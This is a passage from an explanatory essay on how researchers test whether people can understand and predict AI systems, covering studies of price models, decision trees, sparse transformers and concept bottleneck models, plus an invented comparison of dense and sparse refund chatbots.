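Marcus and Davis also advise against testing language models with famous puzzles, which probably appeared in their training data. Researchers can safely reuse an item with people who have never seen it, but an LLM simulator or the target system may have been trained on the published answer.

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 studies of people's mental models of AI. Some studies evaluated what people understood about a particular system, while others explored what they believed about a whole class of systems. Researchers chose their methods based more on the type of system and the customs of their research community than on a theory of what understanding is, particularly in studies of explainable AI and self-driving cars. The review offers nine guidelines for choosing methods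 more deliberately.

Sanchez and colleagues say in their workshop proposal that interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests and drawings rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare. An interview, for example, can reveal only what a person can put into words.

Using several kinds of item partly solves this. Verheyden and colleagues found no validated test for their subject and built one with nine items. Factual questions carried 16% of the marks, predictions 36% and written explanations 48%. Six of the nine items were open-ended, because people can recognise a right answer in a list even when they couldn't have produced it themselves. Scores correlated only weakly with how well participants felt they understood the dashboard (0.26). That feeling correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51).

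### From one test to another, and to better decisions

People's scores on different tests of the same system are related, but not closely enough for one test to replace another. Among Baer and colleagues' participants with accurate heatmaps, about half of those who predicted well could name the AI's rule, compared with 2 of the 28 others. The group whose heatmaps covered 85% of the right region predicted less accurately on average, but slightly more of them named the rule (17 of 51, against 14 of 51 with accurate heatmaps).

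There is weaker evidence that prediction scores indicate how well people make decisions with an AI's help. Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation, one showing similar plates of food and the other listing the ingredients the AI had recognised. People predicted the AI equally well with both. But when they made their own decisions and the AI's advice was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% with ingredients. The researchers suggest that a prediction test forces people to study the explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore them. The study shows that explanation methods with equal prediction scores may not support decisions equally well, but because different people took part in the two experiments, it doesn't show whether individuals who predict well also decide well.

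Verheyden and colleagues tested 70 participants on their understanding of an algorithm and on a practical task, which was to name the group that the algorithm treated worst. Forty-two named the correct group, but participants' understanding scores did not predict who succeeded. However, the dashboard showed at a glance which groups scored worst, so the task required little understanding.

In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), more understanding even seemed to do harm. Forty-eight people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested text with deliberate mistakes. Half had watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half had watched one that also explained how it works. The second group scored better on questions about the assistant but accepted more faulty suggestions and handed in letters with more errors. The researchers suspect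 that people trusted the assistant too much because they felt they understood it.

This result needs replication. The main study's comparison of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the difference went the other way in the eight-person pilot, where mistakes appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned how the assistant works and 22% of those accepted by the others. The researchers had also inserted the mistakes themselves, so knowing how a language model works would not have helped anyone expect them. A prediction test on the assistant's actual suggestions might have shown that neither group understood this part of its behaviour.

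Studies that find no link may also be too small or too imprecise. Random error in two tests weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If understanding and good decisions truly correlate at 0.5, but the tests have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.3, the expected measured correlation is only 0.25. A study with 70 people would fail to detect it nearly half the time. A single question about which group fares worst could easily have a reliability as low as 0.3.

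A better study would give the same observers a prediction test and many decisions in which predicting the system helps. In the shop, assistants could first predict which of the chatbot's prices will be wrong. On another day, they could decide which of its quotes to check against the label before a customer pays. They would lose a little money for each check and more for each wrong price they let through. If the better predictors don't also lose less money, the shop should not use the prediction test to decide who supervises the chatbot.

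## What such tests could show about different architectures

The shop could also use a prediction test to choose between two chatbots. Similar groups of people would each study one chatbot and then predict its answers, and the shop would have a reason to prefer the one people predicted better. Researchers could compare architectures in the same way. An architecture is a system's basic design, such as a decision tree or a neural network, as distinct from what the system learns in training. If people can predict and explain one architecture better than another after the same exposure, it is more legible to them. But a higher score can have other causes, and most studies that varied the system used very small models.

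### Price models with visible and hidden workings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people worked with a model that estimated apartment prices in New York. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants saw a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw a version with eight. Half of each group also saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other half saw the model as a black box, without the weights.

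On the ten ordinary apartments in the main test, the two versions gave the same prices to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in people's predictions came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants studied ten apartments and then predicted the model's prices for new ones. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted best. The published statistics imply that their errors were about 0.8 standard deviations smaller than those of people with a black box, a large difference. But with eight features, seeing the weights seems to have made predictions worse, by about 0.3 standard deviations. A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results.

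The researchers also tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, making it far too high. Participants saw this price before giving their own estimate. Those who had seen the model's weights stayed closer to its price than those with a black box (p = .003).

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The weights may have distracted people from the strange layout, and people may have started from the price they had just predicted the model would give. Participants with a black-box model seem to have assumed that it would lower the price because of the layout, as they would. This projection made their predictions of the model's price too low, but it may also have helped them reach a more sensible price of their own.

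In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and showing them the weights no longer made a difference. The fourth experiment didn't ask participants to predict the model's price. Showing the weights still did harm, so the prediction step can't be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual layout, the harm largely disappeared. Testers who compare systems should therefore score error detection separately, because a presentation that helps people predict a model may not help them correct it.

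### Decision trees, regression and a small neural network

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, compared different kinds of model, but gave people a different task. Participants received the whole model and worked out its output by hand. Each of them did this for three models:

- a decision tree, drawn as a flow chart
- a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into "yes" or "no"
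- a neural network with one hidden layer of three nodes

For the last two, a form led participants through the arithmetic. They then had to say what the model would do if one input changed slightly, but the form had no space to redo the calculation. The researchers balanced the items so that guessing would score 50% on each question, and analysed the answers of 930 people.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both correct |
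|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% (gain 0.54) | 77.3% (gain 0.55) | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% (gain 0.27) | 62.3% (gain 0.25) | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% (gain 0.20) | 53.7% (gain 0.07) | 36.2% |

Decision trees were clearly the easiest. For the neural network, people's answers about the changed input were not significantly better than guessing.

Slack and colleagues put all three models on one scale by counting the operations needed to produce an output. Each branch of a decision tree takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path ends there, and making a comparison. The end of the path takes two more, so a path with five branches takes 17. People made more mistakes on trees as the count rose, but their mistakes on the other two models showed no clear trend.

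The operation counts for the regression and the neural network did not overlap, so the study can't show whether the network was harder because of its design or because it needed a longer calculation. The trees also had the advantage of appearing as flow charts, which many people already know how to read. A fairer comparison would include a tree that takes as many operations as the network. The researchers left out such trees partly because the charts might not have fitted on the screen.

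### Longer rules and new concepts

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used one kind of model and varied its complexity. They wrote sets of rules about what food or medicine would suit an alien under various conditions, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. In six experiments, participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing a condition would change the recommendation.

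Each newly defined concept added about six seconds to people's response time, and each extra line added about one second. Neither significantly affected accuracy, but this doesn't show that complexity is harmless. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Those who remained could follow a complicated rule set if they took longer over it.

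Defining a concept separately and naming it slowed people down by about 8 seconds for food and 13 for medicine, compared with writing the concept into the rules each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. Dividing a system into named parts may therefore make it slower to follow, even when every part is clear.

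### How far these models are from current ones

The neural network that people found so hard had three hidden nodes. A language model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs roughly seven billion multiplications to produce one token. At one multiplication per second, a person would need more than 200 years. Nobody can follow such a model by doing its calculations, so the results for small models can't simply be extended to it.

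The number of operations is also a poor guide to how easily people can learn to predict a system from examples. A huge network that refused every request would be easy to predict, while the simple word-weighting model that Arora and colleagues tested was no easier to predict than BERT. The model's rule is easy to state, but to use it, a person would have to know the weight of every word in a review and add them up.

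A test of a current system has to measure instead whether people can learn its regularities, either from its behaviour or from parts of it that they can read. Several recent designs are meant to make those parts easier to read.

### Sparse networks

In an ordinary, dense network, almost every node influences many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

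In one task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The researchers found that the model detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. This method can fail when a nested list is long. In an invented example, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2 and a simple list with one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 100 tokens averages only 0.02, so the model would treat it as a simple list.

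The real model failed on long nested lists, as the researchers expected from the circuit. They could also make it fail by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. This is evidence that understanding a circuit can help people predict failures on new inputs. But the researchers had built the model themselves. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple, and no comparison group tried to predict the failures from examples alone. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, so on this task the sparse model's behaviour was no easier to predict from the outside, although its workings were easier to read.

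Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, and suggest using small sparse models to learn what to look for in larger dense ones.

Other work on sparse networks examines individual neurons and weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an automated score for how interpretable a model's neurons are. The sparse model scored 0.866 and a dense model of the same width scored 0.667, where random guessing would score 0.5. One neuron, for example, responds to words for loud noises. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes a similar claim about single weights. Neither result shows that people can predict what the model will do, because a person may know what every neuron responds to and still be unable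 to work out the neurons' combined effect.

### Testing people on a model's parts

Researchers can at least test claims about a model's parts with people. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six image models. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated one of a model's internal features, then clicked where they thought it would be active in a new picture. Median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for the best model, on a scale where 50 is chance. Yet DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings when other participants described its features in words. The scores had no significant relation to how well the models performed their tasks, but with only six models the study could easily have missed one.

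The same paper shows how much a ranking can depend on the baseline. In an earlier test of this kind, people chose which of two pictures would activate a feature. They scored 83% for the model ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues repeated the test with example pictures that carried almost no information about the feature. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% and 53.6%, because they could often rule out the wrong picture. Subtracting these baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, by about 26 points to 23. Using the gain formula instead makes the two models about equal, at 0.57 and 0.58.

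### Concept bottlenecks, written reasoning and plans

A concept bottleneck model first predicts which of a list of named concepts are present, such as a bird's red beak, and then bases its output on those predictions. People can correct a concept and see whether the output changes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found that people did this more often when the model had got a concept wrong. Its regression implies that a typical participant made a correction in about 12% of those trials, compared with 3% when the concepts were right. People can therefore spot some displayed errors, although they left most uncorrected. The result doesn't show whether they could predict the model's output on a new picture.

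*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that experts made fewer changes to the concepts as they went on, and interprets this as a sign that they had formed a mental model of the system. The experts may instead have lost interest, as the paper partly concedes. A few prediction questions at the end would have helped to distinguish these explanations. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), "human intervention" means inserting a concept that belongs to the right answer and measuring whether the classifier improves. The classifier's accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points, but this doesn't measure anyone's understanding of it.

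Models that write out their reasoning seem easier to follow. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), participants read a model's answer and its reasoning, then rated statements about the reasoning on a five-point scale. Such ratings can't replace a prediction test. A direct test would compare how well people predict the same model's answers to new questions when it reasons in writing and when it answers immediately.

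If an agent writes a plan before it acts, a tester could show the plan to only half of the observers and compare the two groups' predictions. Observers who see the plan can predict any step it lists, such as opening the settings file, just by reading it. The questions should therefore cover what the plan leaves open, such as what the agent will do if the file is missing, and include cases in which the agent departs from its plan.

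Rong and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 20% of projects that evaluate explainable AI involve people. Claims that a design has readable parts are therefore easier to find than evidence that anyone predicts its behaviour better.

### A comparison of two chatbots

Suppose, for example, that one refund chatbot is a dense network and another is a sparse one. The numbers in this comparison are invented. Both chatbots make the right decision on 90% of ordinary requests. The tester chooses test requests so that each chatbot is wrong on half of them and refuses half of them, which gives a baseline of 50%.

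Observers study 50 requests with one chatbot's decisions, and then predict its decisions on new requests. They get 58% right for the dense chatbot and 71% for the sparse one. The gains are

dense: (58 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.16

sparse: (71 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.42

If each chatbot had 60 observers, and their scores had a standard deviation of 14 points, the 13-point difference would have a margin of error of about five points. The difference would therefore be unlikely to be due to which people happened to observe which chatbot.

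But the tester has compared only one chatbot of each kind. A second sparse network, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, might be harder to predict. To draw a conclusion about sparse networks in general, the tester has to train several chatbots of each kind and treat each as a single observation. With five of each, and a standard deviation of six points between chatbots of the same kind, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly nine points. The difference would still be statistically significant, but its real size could be from about 4 to 22 points.

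Equal accuracy matters because observers who expect a system to be right will predict a more accurate system better. If the systems differ in accuracy, the tester can choose items on which they do about equally well. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* chose its texts this way.

### Other reasons for the higher score

The sparse chatbot may make the mistakes people would make, such as approving a late request because the customer tells a sad story. Observers could then predict it well by projection. To check, the tester can have another group predict both chatbots without seeing any examples. Suppose this group scores 51% for the dense chatbot and 66% for the sparse one. The examples have then improved predictions by only seven and five points, or 0.14 and 0.15 of the possible improvement. The sparse chatbot would be no easier to learn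 about than the dense one. It would still suit a shop that doesn't train its staff, but the staff might be badly surprised when it made a mistake no person would make.

Alternatively, the sparse chatbot's answers may vary less. If the dense chatbot gives its most common decision on each request 75% of the time on average, the ceiling for its observers is 75% and their gain is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32, much closer to the sparse chatbot's 0.42. Developers can usually adjust how random a system's answers are, so such a difference may have little to do with the architecture. The tester should use the same randomness setting for both chatbots.

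The sparse chatbot's decisions may also follow a simpler pattern. Perhaps it refuses most requests that are more than 30 days old, and little else affects its decisions. The tester can give the same 50 examples to a program that looks for simple rules. If the program finds a rule that predicts 70% of the sparse chatbot's decisions, but none that predicts more than 57% of the dense chatbot's, people have probably noticed the same rule. In that case, the sparse chatbot really is easier to predict, but a dense network might have learned the rule too.

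The tester could find out whether the architecture itself matters by training a dense network to copy the sparse chatbot's decisions. If the copy is good enough, people who see only the decisions can't tell the two apart and should predict them equally well. Any advantage of the sparse design would then have to come from showing people its inner workings. The tester would therefore need four groups, with the workings visible or hidden for each network. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a similar design with their price models and found that visible workings could help or hurt.

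If the chatbots have different kinds of output, the tester also has to ask for equally detailed predictions about each. It would be unfair to ask people to predict only "refused" or "approved" for one chatbot but the exact wording for the other.

Finally, observers may have used systems like the sparse chatbot before. Assigning people to the chatbots at random doesn't solve this, because everyone may be more familiar with the same kind. The tester can ask people which kinds they have used and compare scores among those who have used neither, or invent a task that is new to everyone, as Lage and colleagues did with the aliens. If observers see a description of the chatbot, the tester can also swap the descriptions for some of them to see whether scores depend on what people think they are observing. Familiarity may not help, though, since He and colleagues found no clear advantage for regular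 users.

### Legible to whom

One could object that these experiments look for something that doesn't exist. On this view, no architecture is legible in itself, because legibility depends on the observer as well as the system. If a chatbot always gives the same answer to the same request, a second copy of it could predict its answers perfectly. So if any observer is allowed, every such chatbot is perfectly legible, however strange its behaviour seems to people.

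The objection is right that a score needs an observer, and there is some evidence that the choice of observer makes a large difference. Explanations improved the predictions of LLM simulators much more than those of people. Among the image models, people generally found features easier to understand when the model grouped things into broad categories as people do (a correlation of about 0.84, though again with only six models). Observers who group things differently might therefore rank the models differently.

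Tests can still compare architectures. A tax code is harder to read than a children's story for almost everyone who can read both, even though reading difficulty depends on the reader. Similarly, a tester can check whether different groups of observers find the same system easier to predict. Suppose shop assistants score 58% on the dense chatbot and 71% on the sparse one, while software engineers score 66% and 78%. The engineers are better at predicting both, but both groups find the sparse one easier. If the engineers instead scored 78% on the dense chatbot and 70% on the sparse one, there would be no single ranking, and it would be false to claim that sparse networks are more legible without specifying for whom.

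The amount of exposure can also reverse a ranking. The sparse chatbot might be ahead after 50 examples and behind after 500, if its simple rule is easy to notice but its exceptions are hard to learn. To find out which chatbot its assistants can supervise, a shop only needs to test people like those assistants, after as much practice as the assistants will really get.
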